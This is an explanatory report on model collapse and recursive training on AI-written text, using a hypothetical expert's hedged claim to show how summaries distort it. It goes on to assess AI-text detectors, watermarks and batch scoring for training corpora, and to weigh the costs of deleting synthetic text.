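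Plausible errors are also hard to test for, because a model's ability to recognise surprising truths can appear and disappear during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3 on statements such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which sounds false but is true. Even after trillions of tokens of training, the models repeatedly switched between judging whether statements were true and judging whether they sounded true. Test results for one version could therefore be misleading about the next.

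Dr Osei's claim fits the description well. It is new, few people have written about it, and the distorted version, "the compound helps people fall asleep", sounds no stranger than the cautious one. A model would be less likely to adopt a distorted claim that contradicted basic physiology.

None of these experiments reproduces what happens to such a claim in ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues added many documents about invented facts after pretraining. Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch, but the models were small and the study tested preferences between companies. Tian and Rizoiu used a realistic distortion, but concentrated it in a short period of further training. A closer experiment would mix a few dozen mildly distorted summaries with the original paper and spread them through a full pretraining corpus.

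The usual tests of belief would also need to change, because they mostly make a model choose between incompatible answers, such as 350°F and 450°F. A model that believes the compound may help and one that believes it does help could both recommend it to a tired shift worker, and the difference might appear only when someone asked how strong the evidence was.

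## What happens over several generations of models?

When each new model trains on text from earlier models, rare content tends to disappear first, and in extreme cases the later models become useless. Keeping enough human-written text in the corpus can prevent the extreme cases, but it doesn't correct an error that every generation repeats, such as dropping the "may" from Dr Osei's claim.

### The original experiment

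Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024 with an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then gave it each stretch of 64 tokens from those articles and had it generate the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on for nine generations.

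The team measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first model scored 34. When the team kept none of the original articles, later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the team added back a random 10 per cent of the articles each time, the decline was minor. The models given those articles also trained for twice as long, so the articles may not explain the whole difference.

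Over the generations, the models wrote more and more of the text that the first model was most likely to produce. They also began to write some text that it would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, a model's output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

### Why rare content disappears first

Suppose 40 texts discuss Dr Osei's compound and two of them mention Lindqvist's objection. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would mention the objection in about 5 per cent of its own texts. If it wrote 40 texts, the chance that none of them mentioned it would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. If none did, and developers trained the next model on those texts alone, the objection would be lost to that model and to every later model trained only on its predecessor's texts.

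Averaged over many such chains, the share of texts with the objection stays at 5 per cent, because lucky gains balance unlucky losses. Within a single chain, however, variety shrinks. If *x* is the share of texts that mention the objection, the variance is *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero when all the texts agree. The expected variance after *n* generations of 40 texts is

*x*(1 − *x*) × (1 − 1/40)ⁿ.

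On average, 78 per cent of the original variance remains after ten generations and 8 per cent after 100. Eventually, none of the texts mention Lindqvist in 95 per cent of chains, and all of them do in the other 5 per cent.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that this kind of chain always ends in uniformity. They also prove that when each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the curve's variance shrinks to zero while its average drifts ever further from the true value.

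Complete uniformity can take a very large number of generations. In the simplest case, the expected number is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, calculate that at the scale of the web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also find that forgetting is slow in simple distributions when there are many samples.

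A large corpus gives a rare view much less protection, because the chance of losing the view depends mainly on how many texts contain it. If two texts in a billion mention Lindqvist's objection and a model writes a billion new ones, the chance that none mentions it is about 14 per cent. The chance is almost the same if two texts in 40 mention it and the model writes 40 new ones.

### Replacing old text or keeping it

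Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding old text with keeping it. They trained small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new collection of the same size. They trained each later model from scratch, either on the newest stories alone or on those plus all the earlier ones.

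When the team replaced the old stories with new ones each generation, errors on unseen original stories increased with each generation. When the team kept all the stories, errors stayed level or fell. Having more text only partly explained this, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the team replaced the old stories with a set of new ones as large as the set it would have had by keeping them all. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original text, whoever wrote it.

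The researchers also analysed linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, in which the errors can be calculated exactly. If *E* is the first model's expected squared error, the error after *n* generations is

- *E* × *n* with replacement
- *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) when all the data are kept.

After ten generations the error is 10*E* with replacement and 1.55*E* with accumulation. With accumulation it never exceeds (π²/6)*E*, or about 1.64*E*, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to other kinds of statistical model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse arbitrarily fast despite accumulation.

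Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion: collapse can occur when as little as 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic, meaning that a model generated it. They assumed that synthetic data differ from real data in a fixed way. When data are plentiful, the extra error in their simplest case is approximately

*p*² × Δ,

where *p* is the synthetic share and Δ is the size of the mismatch. Collecting more of the same mixture doesn't reduce this error, because the new synthetic data contain the same mismatch.

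Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that larger training sets stop improving the model. The harm from a small share of synthetic data can be slight. Under the formula, the extra error is one ten-thousandth of Δ at 1 per cent synthetic data, and would be about 6 per cent of Δ at 24 per cent, the estimated share of web pages with AI-written text. They also found that the mismatch can harm larger models more, although it may harm very large ones less.

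### What divides the two sides

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. In one case, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, but another said it wasn't collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

| | Shumailov and colleagues | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
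|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to older data | Developers discard all or most of it | Developers keep all of it | The main analysis covers one mixture of real and synthetic data |
| Errors in the synthetic data | Sampling errors and the model's own limits | Random errors that average zero in the mathematical analysis | A fixed difference from real data |
| What counts as collapse | Loss of rare content, then of resemblance to the original | Error that keeps growing | Error that more data can't remove |

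All three results can therefore be true at once. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most dire predictions depend on replacement, which is unrealistic because existing data remains available after a model is trained. They expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much, and they don't expect a catastrophic decline. Their paper shares two authors with the one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so it isn't an independent assessment of that work.

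Developers don't train on all the text they have collected. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) reviewed what developers had disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi models. They concluded that the most realistic assumption is that developers add new text to their old collections and train on a selection from both. The evidence is mostly from older models, since recent reports contain little about training data.

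The most realistic model for expert claims may combine the accumulation that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied with the fixed mismatch that Dohmatob and colleagues assumed, because old papers stay online and summaries of them often err in the same direction.

### Facts can fail while fluency survives

A later model can write fluently but get facts wrong. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and the model's own continuations. They tested it on 500 questions about history, geography, religion and global facts. Accuracy fell while the answers were still confident and in the right format. It began to fall earlier when more of the training text was model-written, and with only model-written text the answers eventually became incoherent.

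In the run with half synthetic text, the second-generation model assigned 95 per cent probability to the correct answer to one question about ancient Indian religion. By the eleventh generation, it assigned 98 per cent to a wrong answer. The original model had also got this question wrong, so the example shows that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy but doesn't show a steady loss of knowledge. Training on text about world religions instead of general articles slowed the decline on religion questions about fifteenfold. The whole study used one small model.

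Some measures of language improve before they get worse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations, restarting from the original base model each time. Rare grammatical constructions disappeared before common ones. A score for how consistently similar sentence structures expressed similar meanings rose to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who checked only the first three generations would have seen it improve.

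Guo and colleagues explain this by comparing models with human learners. When people learn an artificial language from one another in a laboratory, the language becomes more regular at each step. It remains expressive only if the learners also have to communicate with it, which models training on their own output do not have to do.

Another comparison with human culture separates two ways in which copying can fail. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, distinguishes incomplete copies of something true from faithful copies of something that is no longer true. If *q* is the share of facts that a model knows, the share that its successor knows is

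φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − *u*) × *q*.

Here φ is the chance that fresh human text supplies a fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and *u* is the chance that it has changed since the last generation. Knowledge eventually disappears if φ is zero and either σ is below 1 or *u* is above 0.

Le first tested a world in which nothing changed, using a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The initial training corpus was text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations without fresh text, the corpus contained only 20 per cent of its original less common words. With 10 per cent fresh text in each generation it contained 49 per cent, and with 30 per cent it contained 75 per cent. Calculations like the one about Lindqvist's objection predicted these losses to within three percentage points.

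When a pretrained language model was trained only on its own output, it kept more of its rare words than those calculations predicted. Le thinks this is because every generation restarted from the original model, which had already learned many of those words. Restarting doesn't stop the loss of variety altogether. *SIGMA* (2026) reports a mild but steady decline over 50 generations in a similar experiment.

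### A shared error can add up without any collapse

The limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found applies to random errors, which partly cancel out. A simple calculation shows that errors in the same direction add up instead.

Suppose the first model learns an expert's claim correctly from human text, and each model's summaries shift the claim it learned by the same amount, *d*, in the same direction. Suppose also that each later model learns the average of all the versions in its corpus, with every text weighted equally. If the version a model learned is off by *s*, its summaries are off by *s* + *d*.

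**Full replacement.** Each model learns only from its predecessor's summaries, so the shift grows by *d* every time. After ten generations it is 10*d*.

**Accumulation.** The corpus begins with one block of human text, and every generation adds an equally large block of summaries. The first retrained model learns from one correct block and one shifted block, so its shift is *d*/2. The next generation adds *d*/3, the one after that *d*/4, and so on. After ten generations the shift is

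*d*(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) ≈ 2*d*.

**Fresh human text.** Every corpus is 75 per cent new, undistorted human text and 25 per cent summaries by the previous model. The new shift is 0.25(*s* + *d*), which settles at *d*/3 over successive generations.

The table compares these results with what would happen if each generation's error had the same typical size, *d*, but a random direction.

| Corpus for each generation | Shared error, after ten generations | Random errors, typical total after ten generations | Later generations |
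|---|---|---|---|
| Latest summaries only | 10*d* | 3.2*d* | Both keep growing |
| Everything so far, in equal blocks | 2.0*d* | 0.75*d* | The shared error keeps growing slowly; random errors level off near 0.8*d* |
| 75% fresh human text | 0.33*d* | 0.26*d* | Both stay about the same |

Accumulation limits the random errors because their squared sizes add up as 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which stays below 0.65. The shared errors add up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which has no limit but grows slowly, reaching only about 4.2*d* after 100 generations.

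Suppose Dr Osei's "may" expresses a certainty of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each summary adds five points. After ten generations, a model's certainty about the claim would be 100 under full replacement, about 60 under accumulation, and just under 52 with the fresh human text. A user might not notice the difference between 50 and 60, and standard tests of model quality probably wouldn't detect it.

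Real shifts won't stay constant, because a claim can't become more than certain and some chains of summaries settle at a middling level of certainty. The accumulation case is also too pessimistic because it adds no new human text. The 75 per cent case assumes that people never pick up the distortion from AI summaries, so it is too optimistic.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the share of fresh text. It would settle at *d* if models wrote half of each new corpus, and at 9*d* if they wrote 90 per cent. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves, for a simplified way of mixing in real data, that gradually reducing the share of real data fails in the long run. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes the amount of human data needed to rule out collapse as an open question.

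Fresh human text can also be biased. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) analysed a corpus that gains both real and synthetic data in every generation. They proved that the models approach the true distribution if the real data are unbiased, but approach a biased one if the real data share a fixed bias. For example, if scientists leave hedges out of their own abstracts, adding more of those abstracts won't restore the hedges.

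Even with unbiased data, improvement can be slow. When a quarter of the new data is real and that share limits learning, the guaranteed error after *t* generations falls in proportion to *t*^(−0.25), so halving it would take 16 times as many generations. The proof also assumes that the synthetic data are faithful samples of what the previous model learned, and summaries that drop hedges don't meet that assumption.

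### What happens to rare expert views

Keeping old text is the simplest way to protect a rare view. If Lindqvist's paper stays in the archive, a developer who leaves it out of one corpus can include it in the next. If each new corpus fully replaced the old text, omitting the paper once by chance would remove it permanently.

A view can remain in the training data and still be missing from a model's answers. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on accumulating collections of faces that kept the original photographs, the later models still produced varied faces but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. Similarly, a model might train on Lindqvist's paper and never mention it when someone asks about the compound.

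Filtering can make the loss worse. Le trained OPT-125m on its own output for ten generations, each time keeping only the half of the text to which the model assigned the highest probability. The corpus retained 5 per cent of its rare words, against 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. Rare words aren't the same as rare opinions, but a model may also assign a low probability to an unusual claim, whether or not it is true.

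Training on the output of other companies' models can help a rare view spread. Vu and colleagues studied several models that each learned from private data, shared public data and text generated by all the models. The models benefited from one another's private data without seeing it directly. If one developer had licensed a journal that published Lindqvist's reply, other developers' models could learn the objection from that developer's model's answers.

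The same exchange also made the models more alike on shared tasks, so agreement between them about the compound wouldn't be independent confirmation.

### Correcting an error that has already spread

When old text is wrong, keeping all of it in the training data preserves the error. Suppose ten equal blocks of text all overstate Dr Osei's finding, and she then publishes a clear correction. Even if each later generation added one correct block of the same size, the overstated version would still fill half the corpus after ten generations.

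Reaching that level would take 31 generations if people wrote only half of each new block and a model wrote the rest, repeating the overstatement as often as it appeared in the model's own training corpus. Keeping old text preserves its errors as well as its knowledge. A developer who discarded all of it would reach the same level in one generation, but could also lose rare views such as Lindqvist's.

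Le tested how models handle outdated information by inventing 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Some people moved between generations. The training text was a mix of fresh text, which always gave people's current cities, and text from the previous model. The table gives the results when 30 per cent of the text was fresh.

| People who moved between generations | How each model started | Current city | Former city |
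|---|---|---|---|
| None | From the original model | 19% | 0% |
| None | From its predecessor | 65% | 0% |
| 40% | From the original model | 12% | 8% |
| 40% | From its predecessor | 28% | 21% |

Models that built on their predecessors knew more but also gave more outdated answers. By comparison, models trained entirely on fresh text named a former city at most 3 per cent of the time. Le's experiment concerned facts that changed, whereas Dr Osei's finding would have been overstated from the start. But in both cases, the new version has to displace an old one that earlier models keep repeating.

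Corrections take even longer to show up in a model's answers if the model always gives the most common version in its corpus. In one of Le's simulations, 5 per cent of facts changed in each generation. To stay right 70 per cent of the time, a model that gave each version as often as it appeared needed 12 per cent fresh text, while one that always gave the most common version needed 32 per cent, because it kept giving the old version until most of the statements matched the correction.

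### When synthetic text is harmless or useful

Most of the experiments with alarming results train models on unfiltered model output. In practice, developers often choose which synthetic text to use, and some have improved models by mixing rewritten pages with the originals.

Selection works best when it brings in information from outside the model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images, keeping only those that an outside verifier accepted. The images deteriorated badly without the verifier, but with it they ended up looking about as good as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

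However, their mathematical analysis shows that the model converges on the verifier's knowledge. A biased verifier can produce early gains that later stall or reverse. A verifier that treated "may help" and "helps" as equivalent would not protect Dr Osei's hedge. If it scored "helps" higher for clarity, it would push each generation further from her paper.

Guo and colleagues found that how text is selected matters more than how much is removed. They had a larger model score passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they were consistent and whether a summary kept their meaning. Training on the best 70 per cent sustained the link between sentence structure and meaning, while training on a random 70 per cent did not.

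It is less clear whether a model can safely select its own training text. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* shows that, in theory, filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse even without real data. Le found that keeping the likeliest text removed rare words. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because preventing errors from growing is a different goal from preserving rare content, and a model's confidence isn't always the same as the likelihood of its text. Neither result suggests that a model could detect an overstatement it already believes.

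New real data can correct a bias that selection misses. Wang and colleagues proved that an early bias fades if later real data become steadily more accurate. For the sleep study, those data might come from a larger trial, or from articles that quote Dr Osei's paper directly instead of repeating a summary.

Someone has to produce that evidence, and people may do less of this work if they can ask an AI model instead. In a theoretical model, Le assumed that finding an answer independently takes effort worth 30 per cent of the answer's value. People then rely on the AI model until its accuracy falls to 70 per cent, when asking it is no better than finding out for themselves. If they can check an answer with effort worth 5 per cent of its value, and look it up themselves when it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93 per cent, because what they go on to write is correct. Le confirmed these figures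 in simulations but hasn't tested them with real users.

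## Can AI-written text be recognised in a corpus?

The best detectors recognise most AI-written English prose and almost never flag human writing. They miss far more AI text when a model has rewritten a scientific abstract, a task similar to summarising an expert's claims. Even a correct detection doesn't show whether the text reports the expert's claim accurately.

### How detectors work

The company Pangram trains a classifier on pairs of texts, one written by a person and a counterpart written by a language model. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how the developers then run the classifier on a much larger pool of human texts and collect some of those it wrongly flags as AI-written. They have a model write a counterpart to each, add both to the training set and train the classifier again. Without the counterparts, the classifier might learn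 that every text like the flagged ones is human. The procedure also reduced errors on emails, which the developers had deliberately left out of training.

Binoculars, the second detector in the web study by Visokay and colleagues, needs no labelled examples. It relies on language models tending to choose tokens that other language models also rate as probable. Predictability alone is a poor test, because an unusual request produces unusual text. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, for example, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) report that a single model rated a GPT-4 passage about a capybara astrophysicist as less predictable than typical human writing.

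Binoculars corrects for the subject by using two closely related models. If *p* is the probability that the first model gives to a token, the score is

(average of −ln *p* for the tokens in the text) / (average of −ln *p* expected for tokens chosen by the second model).

A strange subject raises both numbers, while a human author's choices mainly raise the first. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as AI-written. In tests from that time, the method caught over 90 per cent of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

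A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds while a model generates text. In one common design, software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary in half at each step, then slightly raises the probability of every token in one half. Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the favoured tokens, which make up about half of ordinary text. If 140 of 200 tokens were favoured, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in 100 million. For 14 of 20 tokens it would be about one in 17, so even a watermark proves little in a short text.

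Hans and colleagues point out that watermarking requires full control of the model. A developer building a corpus could look only for watermarks whose keys other companies had shared, and anyone running an open model can leave the watermark out.

General-purpose models have recently become good detectors too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one document at a time and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each identified 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written documents, Pangram mistook none for AI-written and Gemini mistook one. In a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about the prose only 55 per cent of the time. One member of the team works at Pangram Labs.

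### Which texts they miss

Pangram's developers report even lower error rates. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the detector flags 0.004 per cent of human texts as AI-written and misses 0.34 per cent of AI texts. Outside tests support the figure for human texts much better than the figure for AI texts.

The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and all three detectors caught nearly every text models wrote from a simple request. The researchers then showed models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of these imitations overall and 24 to 29 per cent of the scientific ones.

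Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran a test closer to summarising an expert. They took 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT and had 23 models reduce each one to its key points, then write a new abstract from those points. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5 per cent of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8 per cent of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. It missed 45 per cent of rewrites in the health sciences and 27 per cent in the social sciences. Pangram has since retired version 3.3.2.

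If a detector misses 45 per cent of AI-assisted abstracts, an unflagged abstract is weak evidence of human writing. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that a model had helped with 68 per cent of biomedical abstracts by December 2025. At that rate, out of 1,000 abstracts, the detector would leave 320 human and 306 AI-assisted ones unflagged, so nearly half of the unflagged abstracts would involve AI. The real share could be higher, since many authors only have a model polish their text, which is harder to detect than a full rewrite.

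Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors and tested them on new models. The detectors worked well on most of them, but one trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The worst failures occurred where vocabulary changed most between models. Detectors can also fail on older models, which matters because a corpus mixes pages from many years. Detectors trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly every rewrite but flagged 12 per cent of the human abstracts.

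Papers usually enter a corpus as text extracted from PDFs, which makes detection harder still. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from papers and had models fill the gaps. On extracted text, Pangram 4 caught 69 per cent of the ordinary prose by leading models and 32 per cent of the mathematical proofs. Some of the misses were due to a cautious cut-off. When the researchers lowered it until the detector flagged 0.1 per cent of human passages, the detector caught 87 per cent of the prose.

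The table combines that result with three benchmarks from Visokay and colleagues. It gives the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught.

| AI-written text | Binoculars | Open Pangram model | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, mostly by models from about 2023 | 73% | 72% | About 87% |
| Eight other languages, by models from about 2023 | 15% | 36% | 71% |
| English, written jointly by people and models | 34% | 94% | About 93% |
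| Scientific prose by leading models, from PDFs | 0.1% | 25% | 69% |

Huang and colleagues used a stricter cut-off for the two open detectors than Visokay and colleagues, which explains some of the drop in the last row. Binoculars is of little use outside English, and its 2024 results no longer hold for leading models. According to the statistical model that Visokay and colleagues fitted, Binoculars did barely better than chance on English web pages.

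Several other kinds of text cause trouble:

- **Short text.** The open Pangram model needs at least 50 words, and "Experts say the compound helps people fall asleep" has eight. If someone posts that sentence in a comment thread, a detector scores the whole page as one document.
- **Light editing.** Researchers disagree about what should count. Some benchmarks used by Desai and colleagues label a text as AI prose after any edit by a model, and in one set the lightest edits changed a median of 2 per cent of the words. Pangram applies a label only above a certain amount of editing. Some habits do remain visible: "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026).
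- **Paraphrase.** *DAMAGE* (2025) reports that GPTZero's detection rate for AI-written academic text fell from 99.7 to 60 per cent after software designed to disguise AI text had reworded it. Most people who publish summaries have no reason to disguise them, so this failure probably matters more for cheating than for training data.
- **Translation.** Pangram's own documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's scope, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out. An AI translation of Dr Osei's paper might therefore go unrecognised.

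Cost limits which detectors a developer can use on a whole corpus. Desai and colleagues put the list price for 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. At those prices, checking the 9.7 billion documents that remained in Olmo 3's web data after deduplication would cost about $260 million or $3.6 billion, if the documents were of similar length. The open Pangram model processed 30 pages a second in the web study, so 500 copies could check them all in about a week. Developers are therefore more likely to run a weaker detector on everything and use the expensive ones only on samples.

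### Why a flag means less on some sites

Suppose a developer runs a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.03 on 10,000 pages. If 10 per cent of the pages are AI-written, it flags 900 of those 1,000 pages and 270 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so 77 per cent of the flagged pages are AI-written. If only 1 per cent are AI-written, it flags 90 of those 100 pages and 297 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so 23 per cent of the flagged pages are AI-written. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second collection has far fewer AI-written pages to flag correctly and slightly more human-written pages to flag by mistake.

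In general, if *s* is the share of AI-written pages, the chance that a flag is correct is

sensitivity × *s* / (sensitivity × *s* + false-positive rate × (1 − *s*)).

Government and university sites publish many expert claims and relatively little AI-written text. The next table applies the formula to the open Pangram model, with an assumed sensitivity of 0.72 throughout and the AI shares and false-positive rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for each kind of web address.

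| Pages | AI-written share | False-positive rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com, August 2026 | 29.5% | 5.2% | 85% |
| .edu, August 2026 | 6.1% | 2.2% | 68% |
| .gov, August 2026 | 5.8% | 3.4% | 57% |
| .edu, early 2024 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 41% |
| .gov, early 2024 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 35% |

These figures are rough, because the false-positive rates come from English pages published before 2022, while the AI shares cover all languages. But about two in three flags on government pages from early 2024 would be wrong, and corpora also contain many older pages. A developer who treated each flag as proof would mistake a lot of official advice for AI text.

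A lower false-positive rate almost removes this problem. At the error rates Pangram's developers report for version 4, more than 99 per cent of flagged pages would be AI-written, even if only 1 per cent of all pages were. A developer could use the cheap detector to flag government pages and the expensive one to check them, but this would not catch AI-written pages that the cheap detector missed.

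### Scoring a whole batch

A developer can sometimes learn that a batch contains AI text without knowing which pages a model wrote. In the example above, 10,000 human pages would produce about 300 flags, give or take 17. If 1 per cent of the pages were AI-written, the batch would produce about 387, far more than chance would explain, even though most of those flags would be wrong. However, the developer has to know the false-positive rate precisely. If it were 3.9 per cent instead of 3, a batch with no AI text would produce about 390 flags.

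Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring the batch itself. Their method uses three statistics:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly the frequencies of phrases fall from common ones to rare ones
- how much three small language models differ in their ratings of how predictable each document is.

They expect AI text to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and more agreement between the three models. The method averages each statistic over the batch, leaving out the most extreme documents, and compares the results with a reference sample of text from before AI writing became widespread. The score is the distance

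√((*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)),

where *f* holds the batch's three statistics, μ holds their averages in the older text, and Σ describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. If the three varied independently and a batch lay 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from the averages, its score would be √(1 + 4 + 4), or 3.

To set the threshold, the developer decides what share of clean batches the method may wrongly flag, such as 5 per cent, then scores many clean samples and picks the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed. These samples must be separate from the reference text. When the team reused the 15 reference documents as these samples, the method wrongly flagged 21 per cent of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical texts. With 100 separate documents, the rate was between 4 and 7 per cent for every kind of text.

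The experiments were tiny. One mixed clean sentences with repetitive text written by hand. The method's score closely followed the amount of contamination (rank correlation 0.93), but vocabulary alone did slightly better (0.97). Repetitive templates are much easier to recognise than a fluent AI summary, so this is weak evidence of how the method would do on real web pages.

The team also tested whether removing suspicious text would help a model learn facts, and found no benefit. They put eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70 per cent contaminated and trained a small model on it. With nothing removed, the model recalled seven or eight of the facts, so there was no measurable loss to repair. After they removed 75 per cent of the text, including some of the facts, the model recalled five or six. The experiment shows the danger of removing too much text, but it can't show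 whether the method would help where contamination does harm.

### Authorship is not accuracy

A detector of AI writing doesn't detect distortion. All the methods described so far look at style, word choice or predictability, and none compares a text with what the expert said. Four texts about Dr Osei's study would probably give these results:

| Text | Likely result from a good detector | Is her claim distorted? |
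|---|---|---|
| An AI summary that keeps her name, her "may" and the 84 adults | Flagged | No |
| A long AI summary that says the compound helps everyone sleep | Flagged | Yes |
| A journalist's own article that calls the compound a cure | Not flagged | Yes |
| Her paper, after a model has corrected the grammar | Depends on how much it changed | No, if she checked the changes |

Even a perfect authorship detector would therefore be a poor test of accuracy. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about volume, that half of the AI summaries and 30 per cent of the human ones overstate a claim. Half of the texts the detector flagged would not overstate the claim, and 30 per cent of those it passed would.

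Desai and colleagues asked models a more informative question by separating who wrote the prose from who had the ideas, meaning the claims and their organisation. A faithful AI-written summary of Dr Osei's paper contains her ideas in a model's prose. In such texts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person 99 per cent of the time, but recognised the prose as AI-written only 81 per cent of the time. This distinction could help a developer tell a summary of human work from an article a model invented. It wouldn't reveal that a summary had dropped the word "may" from a claim, because the idea would still appear to be a person's.

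### Comparing a summary with its source

A checker needs both the summary and the original to find distortion. Developers can use a language model as the judge. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model break the task into specific questions, such as ones about consistency or attribution. The judge scored each text from 1 to 10 on every question. A small program, trained on English examples that people had labelled, then used the scores to classify the text as faithful or unfaithful.

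The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Outside English, their best judge reached 82 per cent on answers based on supplied evidence and 75 per cent on summaries of BBC news articles. Accuracy on the summaries ranged from 65 per cent in Amharic to 86 per cent in Spanish. The judge was an open model from 2025, and a current one might do better.

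An accuracy of 75 per cent is too low for a developer to rely on a single verdict. If 100 of 1,000 summaries were unfaithful and the judge was 75 per cent accurate on both kinds, it would flag 75 unfaithful summaries and 225 faithful ones, so only a quarter of its flags would be correct.

A general verdict on faithfulness may also miss small changes in certainty, since a paper saying that a compound may help seems to support the claim "the compound helps". The judge that Belem and colleagues used to compare the certainty of two texts is better suited to detecting these changes, though its ratings agreed only moderately with people's. To check attribution, a judge would have to match each claim with the person who made it. Sheth and colleagues' results cover only the overall verdict, so they don't show how often a judge would detect that "Dr Osei" had been changed to "experts".

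All these comparisons require the source, which is easiest to find when a page links to an open-access paper. Summaries that have lost the most information are the hardest to check. For example, "Experts say the compound helps people fall asleep" contains no name, study or date that a developer could use to trace the claim to Dr Osei.

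## What can be done besides deleting AI-written text?

Deleting AI-written text would remove many distorted summaries from a corpus, but also many of the papers they summarise. Developers could instead keep the text and change how much a model learns from it, or give the model experts' own words when it answers. Researchers have tested only a few of these measures, mostly on small models.

### What deletion costs

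In the invented corpus of three primary documents that include Dr Osei's "may" and 40 AI summaries that omit it, 7 per cent of the texts have the right wording. A filter that deleted 36 of the summaries would raise that to 43 per cent, but the four remaining summaries would still outnumber the originals. If the filter also deleted two of the originals because a model had polished them, only one text in five would have the right wording.

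Such losses are likely in medicine. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that a developer with a perfect detector who deleted everything it flagged would lose about nine in ten of the newest biomedical papers. In the small experiment by Myakala and colleagues, heavy filtering also removed facts that the model would otherwise have learned.

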